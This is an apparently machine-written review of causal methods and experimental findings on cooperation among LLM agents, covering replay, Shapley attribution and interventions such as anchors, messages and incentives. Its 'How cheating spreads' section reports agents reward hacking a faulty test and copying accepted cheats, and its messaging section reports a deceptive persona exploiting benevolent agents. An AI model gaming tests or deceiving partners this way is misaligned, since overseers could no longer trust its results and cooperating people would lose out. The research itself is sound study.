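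Suppose four players each start with 1 unit in a public goods game with a multiplier of 2, and the experimenter makes two of them contribute and the other two keep their units. The contributors end with 1 unit each and the others with 2, so contributing appears to lower a player's payoff by 1 unit. But if all four contributed, each would end with 2 units, and if none did, each would end with 1, so making everyone contribute raises each player's payoff by 1 unit. Comparing players within the group gives the wrong sign because the two who keep their units also receive half of the multiplied contributions.

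*Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes two forms of interference. Social spillovers occur when behaviour influences connected peers. For example, one agent's cooperation may lead another to reciprocate. Competitive spillovers occur when treating one party affects its rivals, such as when a restrained assistant leaves more capacity for the others.

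Experimenters can sometimes account for interference between agents. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes methods that estimate an agent's direct response to its own treatment separately from the spillover, usually by assuming some structure for the interference. One such assumption is partial interference, where agents affect only others in their own cluster, so the experimenter can randomise whole clusters. This would work for groups that never mix, but not for the imitation simulations of Willis and colleagues, where users join new groups and can copy anyone, so the smallest independent unit is the whole population of 512.

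The counterfactual can also be a population whose members never interact. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents using small open models discuss contested topics for ten rounds. They paired every group run with a solo run, which had the same first round but then showed each agent only its own earlier replies. The groups ended with less diverse opinions than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. But the solo agents also lost 44% of their diversity on average, so without the solo runs, the groups' whole loss would have looked like an effect of discussion.

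### Why hundreds of agents may count as ten

Agents in one run share a history, so their results tend to resemble one another, and each extra agent adds less information than an independent observation would. Statisticians describe the resemblance by a correlation, ρ. For a run with m agents,

effective sample = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 256 agents and a correlation ρ of 0.1, the effective sample is 256 / 26.5, or about 10. Adding agents to a run hardly helps, because the effective sample can never exceed 1 / ρ, which is 10 here. Ten separate runs of 256 agents would give an effective sample of about 97.

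*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) looked for such correlations among eight copies of a Qwen3 model. The copies discussed a budget for 30 rounds and answered an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after. The estimated correlation between the changes in their answers ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, depending on the condition. At the upper end, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones.

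Those figures are a poor guide to cooperation, where the correlation could be much higher. If everyone in a group cooperates until the group collapses and nobody does afterwards, a researcher can infer nearly everything about the other agents from one agent's record, so the run counts as little more than one observation. A researcher also can't estimate the correlation from a single run, because the estimate depends on how much runs differ. Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each interacting population as one observation, however many agents it contains.

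Many experiments are small when counted this way. With three runs in each of two conditions, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs into two sets of three. Even if every run with the rule does better than every run without it, a two-sided test based on those divisions gives a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The lowest possible p-value is 0.03 with four runs per condition and 0.008 with five. Curvo and colleagues' fishery tests had three runs per model. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with identical settings and different random seeds, which is enough to distinguish a pattern from chance events in a single run.

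### Replay, step by step

Randomised runs give an average over many histories. Finding out what one agent's conduct changed in a particular history requires replay:

1. Save the state of the simulation just before the conduct in question.
2. Restart from that point with one thing changed.
3. Let all the other agents respond to the change.
4. Repeat many times.
5. Restart from the same point equally often with nothing changed, and compare the two sets of continuations.

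The saved state must include more than the conversation. *WhatIf* (2026), a tool for exploring policies with large simulations, stores every agent's state, decisions, messages and prompt history after each round. A user can then copy everything up to a chosen round and continue from there under different conditions.

If the saved state is missing anything, the replay can be wrong without any visible sign. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states in an environment where tools failed at random and a fixed program chose every action. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing them could not have revealed an error. But they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state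 omitted the random number generator's position, so the copies met different failures from the original. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original run.

A restored run must match the original exactly to support a claim about what would have happened in that run with the same random draws. To estimate how often a change would have helped, restored runs need only have the same range of outcomes as the original would have had.

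The change must also leave the simulation in a state that could have occurred. Suppose an agent in a fishery took 20 tons of fish from a lake, and the experimenter edits the record to say 10. If the lake still has 20 tons less fish, the record contradicts the stock, and the other agents may be reacting to that contradiction. To estimate the full effect of the smaller catch, the experimenter has to restart the simulation from before the catch, or correct the stock as well as the record.

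The third step often matters most in a social dilemma. In the public goods group with two collective and two selfish GPT-5.4 Mini programs, each collective user earned 37 units. If one of them had defected in every round, the others would have stopped cooperating, leaving that user with 20.5 units and cutting the group's total from 154 to 81. An analyst who kept the other three programs' recorded moves and recalculated the payoffs would estimate 47 units for that user and wrongly conclude that defecting would have increased the user's earnings.

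### Measuring the models' own randomness

Unchanged replays are needed because language models rarely produce exactly the same output twice from the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that hosted models can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because the arithmetic depends slightly on which other requests the computer is processing. A model run locally with a fixed seed and one request at a time did replay exactly.

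*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* measured how large this variation can be. Seven DeepSeek agents played Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles discuss their suspicions and vote each day on whom to eliminate. The researchers saved the state of 30 games at the start of each day. They then replayed each day, rewording one speaker's messages without changing their content, and let the others discuss, vote and act. All replays of a day used the same model responses up to the first reworded message, so nothing earlier could cause the replays to differ.

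In replays where a speaker used simpler language, about 16% of the other players' votes differed from those in the original game. But 14% also differed in unchanged replays, and the two-point gap was within the range of chance. The study comprised 4,335 replays, but the researchers treated the 30 games as the independent units when calculating uncertainty, because replays of one game share its players and history.

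Unchanged replays also correct for the way investigators choose cases. People investigate runs that collapsed, and a run that collapsed probably had some bad luck. Suppose 70% of replays survive when investigators change one agent's conduct, and 40% survive when they change nothing. The change then raised the chance of survival by 30 points, whereas comparing the changed replays with the original collapse would suggest 70. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses this subtraction to score proposed explanations of agents' failures. Its placebo repeats the agent's original action at the same step, using the same restart procedure, so any effect of restarting cancels out.

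A third branch can strengthen the test. In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han continued each saved run in three branches, one unchanged, one with a system rule broken, and one with that rule restored. If the outcome worsens when the rule is broken and recovers when it is restored, the change is less likely to be an unrelated side effect of tampering. For a shared resource, the rule might be the one that reports everyone's last harvest.

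### Necessary and sufficient causes

Replays and randomised runs both produce rates, such as how often a population collapses with and without a fine. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who govern online communities draw two different conclusions from such rates and often confuse them. They may conclude that a cause is necessary, meaning the outcome would not have happened without it, or that it is sufficient, meaning that introducing it would have produced the outcome.

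Let p₁ be the rate of the outcome when the cause is present and p₀ the rate when it is absent. Then

- probability of necessity = 1 − p₀ / p₁
- probability of sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)

Their example uses invented figures for a bot that replies to the first uncivil message in a simulated discussion. The cause is the bot's absence, and the outcome is escalation to severe harassment. Of 1,000 threads, 300 escalate without the bot and 80 with it, so its absence accounts for 220 escalations. Of the 300 threads that escalated without the bot, 220 would have stayed civil with it, so the probability of necessity is 73%. Of the 920 threads that stayed civil with the bot, the same 220 would have escalated without it, so the probability of sufficiency is 24%.

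A moderator reviewing one thread that escalated should use the 73%, because the bot would probably have prevented the escalation. A designer deciding whether to pay for the bot everywhere should use the 24%, because most threads that stayed civil would have done so anyway. Similarly, for the operator of the API, a fine that would probably have prevented last week's collapse may make no difference on most days.

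Both formulas assume that the cause does not depend on anything else that affects the outcome, and that it never prevents the outcome. An experimenter guarantees the first assumption by assigning the cause. If the second is false, the formulas give only minimum values. In the example, the probability of necessity could then be anything from 73% to 100%, and the probability of sufficiency anything from 24% to 33%.

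The second assumption is doubtful in social dilemmas. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk games, GPT-5.6 Luna groups that were slightly ahead of schedule often missed the target, so an extra early contribution could help one group reach the target and cause another to miss it. Goyal and colleagues suggest looking at how effects vary between cases as well as at the average, which would show whether a rule helps some groups and harms others.

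### Dividing an outcome among several agents

Necessity is hard to judge when several agents bring about an outcome together. Suppose three players cooperate in a four-player collective-risk game where two contributions are enough to prevent the disaster, and the total payoff is 9. If any one of the three had defected, the other two would still have prevented the disaster and the total would have been 10, so each player's cooperation seems to have reduced the total by 1. Yet if all three had defected, the total would have been 4, so their joint cooperation raised it by 5.

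The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, divides that 5 among them. Start with everyone defecting and switch the three to cooperation one at a time:

| Cooperators | Total payoff | Change from the latest switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | – |
| 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 10 | +7 |
| 3 | 9 | −1 |

The order is arbitrary, so the method averages over all possible orders. Each player is equally likely to switch first, second or third, and each one's share is

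(−1 + 7 − 1) / 3 = 5/3

The three shares add up to 5. The fourth player defected throughout and gets no share of it.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The −1 is the effect of one player's cooperation given that the other two cooperated, so it can be used to decide whether one of them could safely have stopped. This holds for only one player, because the group would lose 5 if all three stopped. The 5/3 is each player's fair share of what the three achieved together, so it suits an operator dividing a reward. An operator who used −1 instead would penalize all three players for preventing a disaster. The 5/3 does not predict the effect of one defection, which would have raised the total.

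Changing one agent at a time can also give agents too much credit. If exactly two players cooperate, the total is 10. It would have been 3 if one of them had defected and 4 if both had. Each player therefore seems to have added 7, or 14 in total, but together they added only 6. Their Shapley values are 3 each, which sum to 6.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) first use a simpler test, which an agent passes if it was a necessary part of some set of agents whose actions guaranteed the outcome. All three cooperators pass, because any two of them guarantee that the disaster is prevented and one alone does not. Mu and Najib then use Shapley values to measure degrees of responsibility, which requires deciding what everyone else would have done.

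In one example, two cars reach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. If both had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 12%, a reduction of 88 percentage points to divide between them. The first car's share is 64 points and the second's is 24, because braking by the first would have reduced the risk more. The collective-risk example likewise used defection as the alternative to cooperation. A different alternative, such as cooperating in half the rounds, would give different shares.

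Agents can also cause an outcome without being to blame for it. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen sharing a lake whose fish stock collapses if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish and so believes that his own restraint would change nothing. Testing one fisherman at a time therefore assigns almost no blame to anyone. Friedenberg and Halpern instead ask what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and what its members would have had to give up to do so. They then divide the group's blame among the members by Shapley value. If the fishermen had no means of coordinating, there is little blame to divide. By that standard, anonymous assistants that cannot communicate could cause a collapse and bear hardly any blame for it.

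### Finding the decisive moment in one run

An investigator may also want to know when a collapse became unavoidable. Shah keeps an agent's run fixed up to a given step, has the model make that decision again, and lets the run continue from there. Repeating this at every step helps show how much the outcome depends on each decision, but an irrelevant early step can seem important because restarting there also gives the agent another chance at the decisive later step. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still clearly changes the outcome. Suppose a fishery collapsed in the sixth month. If it often survives in replays from the fourth month but never in replays from the fifth, the fourth month's harvest is the first to examine.

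Sometimes two steps cause a failure only in combination. Shah tested the Shapley method on an artificial process designed to fail this way. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps, close to the correct total of 0.91, and about 0 to an irrelevant step. The one-step method assigned credits that added up to more than 0.91. Shah's tests used small artificial processes with known answers, not populations of agents.

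The main obstacle in large groups is the amount of computation. An exact calculation for 64 different agents would need the outcome for every possible combination of them, about 18 billion billion. Sampling 100 random orders, with ten replays of each combination along the way, would take about 65,000 replays. That is practical for written strategies, but per-round agents playing 20 rounds from the start would need about 83 million model calls. A more practical option is to change one agent at a time. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes a method called C3 that fixes the history before one agent's decision and samples alternative messages or actions for that agent alone. This method can miss causes that have an effect only in combination.

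### Why a stated reason is not a causal test

Asking agents what they would have done otherwise may not reveal the answer, though it would be far easier than testing it. A model's account of its choice is more text from the same model, and it can be plausible without describing what produced the choice. In Huynh and colleagues' study, several models could correctly identify when paying was not worth the risk but kept paying anyway.

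Reading the transcript has the same weakness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that a label assigned after reading a finished run cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. According to Shah, the best language-model judges on one benchmark identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time. A correct answer can also mislead. When Han deliberately broke the rule for deciding which reports to accept as evidence, the agents still reached the correct answer in 43 of 72 cases, so examining only failures would have missed most of the violations.

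A stated reason is still useful as a hypothesis. If an agent says it defected because its partner had just defected, an experimenter can restart the run from just before the decision, change the partner's last move to cooperation, and see whether the agent defects less often than in unchanged replays. If it doesn't, the partner's move was not the reason. Similarly, CoopEval's comparison of rules is much better evidence of why its models cooperated than its tally of their stated reasons.

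### How far the answer carries

A counterfactual estimated in a simulation describes the simulation and may not hold elsewhere. Goyal and colleagues call such results "simulator-conditional" and propose a demanding standard for applying them elsewhere: the simulated rates with and without the intervention should both be close to the real ones. Matching only the rate without the intervention is not enough. In their example, the simulator correctly estimates that 30% of threads escalate without a bot, but it estimates that 8% escalate with the bot when the true rate is 20%. The probability of necessity is then 33%, not the 73% calculated from the simulated rates.

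Simulated people are especially likely to fail in this way. The agents in Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' study roughly matched people's average cooperation but responded differently to their neighbours' moves, and a replay that changes one neighbour's move depends on that response. Downes and colleagues make the same point more generally. Studying cooperation means studying how individuals decide, so a realistic overall level of cooperation cannot make up for unrealistic decisions.

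Simulations of AI assistants have an advantage here, because they can use the same models that people deploy. They still have to reproduce the prompts, the mix of models, the information each assistant receives and the way users switch between assistants. An operator could test a simulation by introducing a rule in randomly chosen, separate parts of the real service and comparing the resulting change with the simulation's prediction.

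## What controlled interventions have found about the causes of cooperation

Experimenters have changed who belongs to a group, what its members can see, whether they can talk and what they can earn, and compared the outcomes. Most of these experiments used groups of two to 50 agents, and several used only one model.

### Adding agents that always cooperate

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few steady cooperators change how everyone else behaves. Ten agents played ten rounds of a public goods game with a multiplier of 3, each contributing a share of its current wealth. In some groups, one or two agents were "anchors", programs that contributed all their wealth every round. The other agents used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The researchers also varied whether agents saw individual contributions or only the average, and whether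 they knew when the game would end. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 108 groups, and their analysis accounted for similarities between agents in the same group.

In anonymous groups without anchors, the share that DeepSeek-V3 agents contributed fell by 3.1 percentage points a round. With one anchor it fell by 0.2 points, and with two it rose by 1.2. These figures exclude the anchors' own contributions, so the anchors changed how much the other agents gave. Not every model needed anchors to keep contributions from falling. By the same estimates, Gemini's contributions rose by 1.3 points a round without them, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4.5.

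The paper nevertheless calls the result an "illusion of alignment" in its subtitle, mainly because of a test after the tenth round. Each agent played once more with nine strangers and no anchors, keeping only a summary of its beliefs. Agents from anchored groups did not give significantly more than the others, except for GPT-4.1 after public games with two anchors, which gave an estimated 2.1 tokens more. DeepSeek gave about 4 of its 10 tokens whatever its history, Gemini gave much more and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

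"Illusion" is a fair word for the claim that anchors teach agents a lasting norm, but that doesn't mean the cooperation was fake. An agent that gives when its groupmates give, and stops among strangers, would produce exactly this pattern, and many people behave that way too. The anchors therefore have to stay for the cooperation to last. But an anchor always ends a round with less than an equally rich groupmate that gave less, and users who copy high earners would never copy it.

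Hu and colleagues also argue that anchors made the other agents more selfish underneath, since their contributions fell by 4.1 points relative to what they expected others to give. This evidence is weak because the measure can fall when agents expect more from others but give the same amount. For example, if an agent and seven groupmates each give 50% and two anchors give everything, the agent's nine groupmates give 61% on average. If the agent expects 56% and keeps giving 50%, it scores −6 points, although it is no less generous than before.

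Other experiments show that steady cooperators can have no effect or the opposite effect. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a small open model play anonymous ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in every possible pair. In some populations, the researchers prompted two of the five to keep cooperating and not retaliate. The other three then cooperated more if they were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, a 7B DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo-3-7B-Think), but less, on average, if they were Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B.

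In a game with a threshold, generous partners can make an agent's own contribution unnecessary. Huynh and colleagues placed one model with five scripted partners that each contributed the maximum of 4 units every round, enough to reach the group's target by themselves after six rounds. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 4.5 units in total, compared with about 20 among copies of itself. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 10.9 and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 15.3, also less than usual. This free-riding did not stop the group from reaching its target. A generous agent can also help a group reach the target without changing how the others behave. Six Qwen agents almost always missed the target because they skipped the last contribution, but five Qwen agents and one Grok agent usually reached it because Grok's extra contributions covered the gap.

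A steady cooperator may matter more if it has many connections. In *NetworkGames*, 50 agents using Llama 3.2 3B, each with a personality type, played prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbours in a network with a few highly connected hubs. With types assigned at random, both players cooperated in 43.8% of games. Giving the five best-connected agents a sociable, considerate type raised this to 67.5%, and giving them a commanding, competitive type lowered it to 28.0%. The direction was the same with 300 agents. But these averages include the hubs' own games, and no run gave the same personalities to five poorly connected agents, so the results don't separate the effect of the hubs' position from the effect of their conduct.

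### Hiding what the neighbours did

Agents in *NetworkGames* normally read what share of their neighbours' moves had been cooperative in the previous round. Removing that line, while keeping the record of each pair's own games, cut the reported cooperation rate from roughly 45% to 25%. The rate counts games in which both players cooperated, however, not cooperative choices. The average payoffs make it possible to work out the share of choices as well:

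| Network | Both cooperated, line shown | Both cooperated, line hidden | Cooperative choices, line shown | Cooperative choices, line hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 48% | 24% | 67% | 43% |
| Few shortcuts | 46% | 25% | 65% | 45% |
| Many shortcuts | 37% | 25% | 58% | 43% |
| Hubs | 42% | 23% | 61% | 43% |

The drop in cooperative choices is therefore 15 to 24 points, which is still large. The intervention also removed nearly all the differences between networks, as one would expect if agents no longer reacted to the wider neighbourhood.

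Hiding the pair's own history seemed to have almost no effect on cooperation. Agents cooperated in 49.0% of choices when they could see it and 49.3% when they could not. But that test used isolated pairs, and nobody hid the history inside a network, so the two results do not show that neighbours matter more than a partner's past conduct. The average could also have stayed the same because agents punished defectors less and rewarded cooperators less, and the two changes cancelled out. This small model also relied heavily on its assigned personality, cooperating 76% of the time when assigned a "feeling" type and 22% when assigned a "thinking" type, which left little room for reciprocity.

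Deleting a line from a prompt also changes its wording, and changing the format alone can affect cooperation. A stronger test would keep the line but replace the true figure with one from another part of the network. If cooperation stayed high, the cause would be the mention of neighbours rather than how they behaved.

Being watched affects cooperation separately from watching others. Jung and colleagues told agents in one-round games either that future opponents would see their choice or that it was anonymous. Expecting to be seen raised cooperation by 11.6 points in the reasoning models and 3.9 points in the other two. In the public goods game of Hu and colleagues, showing individual contributions slowed the decline by 3.1 points a round, about as much as one anchor did. Showing contributions let agents both see others and be seen, so this result doesn't separate the two effects.

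### Letting agents talk

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, switched messages on and off for agents using Gemma 3 12B. The agents played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas, with 15 games for each pairing and condition. The software reversed 10% of moves at random, so an agent could not tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. Among agents with no hidden motive, messages raised the rate of return to cooperation after both players had defected from 9% to 22%.

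In a four-player game, each agent could harvest a shared crop or do unpaid cleaning that kept the crop growing. The researchers placed one agent with a different hidden persona among three alike. These are the payoffs per round, first without messages and then with them:

| One agent | Three others | The one agent's payoff | Each other agent's payoff | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Benevolent | 3.76 → 7.13 | 2.14 → 1.38 | 10.18 → 11.27 |
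| Deceptive | Neutral | 3.92 → 7.87 | 2.03 → 1.21 | 10.01 → 11.50 |
| Neutral | Benevolent | 4.03 → 1.50 | 1.72 → 2.39 | 9.19 → 8.67 |
| Benevolent | Neutral | 2.03 → 2.17 | 2.45 → 2.07 | 9.38 → 8.38 |

In a group of one deceiver and three benevolent agents, messages nearly doubled the deceiver's payoff. The benevolent agents could not withhold the benefits of cleaning from the deceiver alone. Judged only by the group total, messages succeeded in the two groups with a deceiver and failed in the two without one, where the agents cleaned too much and left part of the crop unharvested.

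### Changing what cooperation pays

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, isolated the private incentive to help. An agent could answer its own question for a certain 0.35 points, or pay a cost k to find a hidden hazard in its partner's task. A scripted partner ensured that the team succeeded if, and only if, the agent paid. Success was worth 1 point in total, of which the agent received a share α. The payoffs, leaving out an amount that was the same either way, were

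- help: α − k
- don't help: 0.35

Helping is therefore worthwhile when α is above 0.35 + k. Malenfant varied α and k while holding the partner's behaviour and the value of success fixed, and collected 3,015 decisions from each model.

Three of five models switched to helping close to the predicted boundary. Across nine costs, the share at which a model began to help most of the time differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Nemotron helped in none of 405 decisions just below the boundary and in 404 of 405 just above it. The private return was clearly a cause of helping for these three models.

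Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions in which helping lowered its own payoff, compared with 46.3% for Opus 4.8. Both models could correctly identify which choice had the higher payoff, so they had not misread the game. Results from the collective-risk experiments were less orderly, and most models barely reacted to the level of risk. However, agents in those experiments had to work out expected payoffs over ten rounds, whereas this choice involved one explicit comparison.

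### A recovered server that agents crowded

Ezaki and colleagues studied coordination rather than willingness to cooperate, but their matched branches identify causes unusually well. In their experiment, a server recovered while the status report still listed it as unavailable. The researchers changed one input at a time and counted each matched set of groups, not each agent, as one observation.

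When agents could see recent traffic, adding a 69-word explanation of how the server might recover cut GPT-6 Luna's missed deadlines from 60.9% to 6.8%. A reminder of similar length about rules already in the prompt cut them only to 51.6%, so most of the drop came from the information in the explanation rather than its length.

Sharing news of the recovery did not lead groups to use both servers fully. Nine jobs remained, and the servers could finish eight. After seeing a successful request, groups using Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 finished about six, because nearly everyone chose the recovered server. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite groups finished 4.9, because too many agents chose the smaller server. Independent agents could have averaged 7.4 if each had chosen the recovered server with about 74% probability. Luna and Haiku groups still did not use both servers fully when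 agents were told how many others were waiting.

The most informative test gave agents a random number with no instructions about its use. Groups got no number, one number shared by all nine agents, or nine different numbers. The second and third conditions used exactly the same prompts, sorted into groups differently. These are the average numbers of jobs finished, over 24 groups per condition:

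| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol agents chose the recovered server 160 times out of 216 when they were given the same numbers and 158 times when they were given different ones. Although this rate hardly changed, the groups finished two more jobs with different numbers, because the different inputs led some agents to choose differently from their neighbours. Haiku ignored the numbers, so it would need explicit instructions. The loss from crowding also depended on scarcity, and nothing was wasted when the recovered server could handle all the remaining jobs or when agents had another round.

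### One coordinator or an agent for each user

Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent coordinating for all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested 77 scenarios across four settings, including the shared token budget, and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. Teams that could exchange messages did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With Opus 5, these teams achieved 81% of the best possible value when merging software changes before a deadline, compared with 92% for the coordinator. When agents made group bookings or orders, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

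The comparison supports a claim about the whole arrangement, but it does not show that competing interests caused the losses, because splitting one agent into several also splits the information and leaves nobody in charge. In the clinic setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full calendar. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams succeeded in 57% of cases and its coordinator in 93%. When one call contained all the facts, the figures were 93% and 97%. The gap fell from 36 points to 4, so scattered information accounted for most of it. For Opus 5, the gap barely changed, from 14 points to 12.

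The main problem with Opus 5's agents was that they tended to book urgent patients on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Instructing them to book the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised the teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator had a success rate of 84.3%, but without those instructions.

For group bookings, the researchers reran episodes in which a Claude team had failed. Unchanged reruns succeeded 45.5% of the time with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5, so chance contributed to the original failures. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised these rates to 73.1% and 62.3%. Restricting checkout to a lead agent made almost no difference. Many agents had committed to a booking before another user's request reached them, so making them less selfish would not have fixed the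 problem.

The effect of talking also varied between settings. On the token budget, Opus 5 teams reached 30% of the best value with messages and 7% without. In the clinic, where agents could read shared notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%).

### How cheating spreads

The largest set of experiments on whether behavior spreads between agents studied cheating on programming problems, not a social dilemma. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with a faulty automated test that no correct solution could pass. Agents cheated if they got past the test by means the instructions forbade. The 17 preregistered experiments used six commercial models and included 20,111 agents.

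In the small-team experiments, Vaid controlled what each agent saw of its teammates' work, so the differences between conditions are causal. Seeing one cheat that the system had accepted, rather than none, raised the share of agents that cheated by 52 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna (to 96%), 77 for GPT-4.1 (to 86%) and 41 for GPT-5.6 Terra (to 58%). The system's acceptance of the cheat also mattered. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying by Luna from 96% to 68%. Cheating did not spread this way in every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

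One experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on Luna, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Each network included one planted agent that cheated and 64 planted agents that were honest. On the first problem, 30% of the other agents were cheating by the last round when the planted honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. Because the experimenter controlled the warnings, this difference is evidence that they reduced cheating. However, the sample is small, since agents in the same network influence one another and the counts imply only four networks per condition.

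Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. This difference does not establish that cheating neighbours cause cheating, because only the planted cheater was assigned at random. Cheating neighbours were more common in later rounds and rarer where honest agents posted warnings, and both the round and the warnings could affect an agent's conduct in other ways. An agent that keeps cheating may also cause its neighbours to cheat.

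Some agents cheated without having seen a neighbour cheat. In the silent networks, 11% of 764 agents, or about 84, cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. At most 24 of them could have seen it, six in each network. Some of the others may have cheated because they watched honest teammates fail the test, which raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment. On another problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. The 42-point gap therefore should not be read as the effect of having a cheating neighbour, although the small-team experiments leave little doubt that there is one.

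### Which causes recur

A cause deserves more confidence when different researchers find it with different models and games. By that standard, the conduct of others is the best-supported cause, but its direction is not fixed:

| What changed | Evidence | Does the direction agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents' conduct | Hu and colleagues, Jung and colleagues, Huynh and colleagues, *NetworkGames*, Vaid | Agents often move towards what they see, but some exploit it or stop once a target is safe |
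| The agent's private return | Malenfant, CoopEval | Mostly, though Fable 5 helped at almost any price |
| Messages | Tirapongprasert and colleagues, Paliskara and colleagues, Vaid | No, it depends on the setting and on who is talking |
| Being observed | Jung and colleagues, Hu and colleagues | Yes, but the second study also let agents observe others |
| Personality of the hubs | *NetworkGames* | One study, which did not isolate position |
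| Different inputs within a group | Ezaki and colleagues | One study, with clear gains in two of four models |

The mixed results on how other agents' conduct affects cooperation could be explained by agents responding to the game as well as copying others. Generous partners make further giving unnecessary when a threshold is within reach, but not in a public goods game where every contribution adds to the total. The experiments also used different models, so they cannot establish that the game explains the difference. A test would need the same model to play both games, with the same share of scripted cooperators and the same information about them.

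Group size limits how far the findings on any of these causes generalise. In the public goods experiment with anchors, two agents made up 20% of a group of ten, but they would make up only 3% of a group of 64, and an agent that saw only the average would barely notice them. It is unknown whether cooperation in larger groups would depend on the number of anchors or on their share of the group, and written strategies would make this easy to test.
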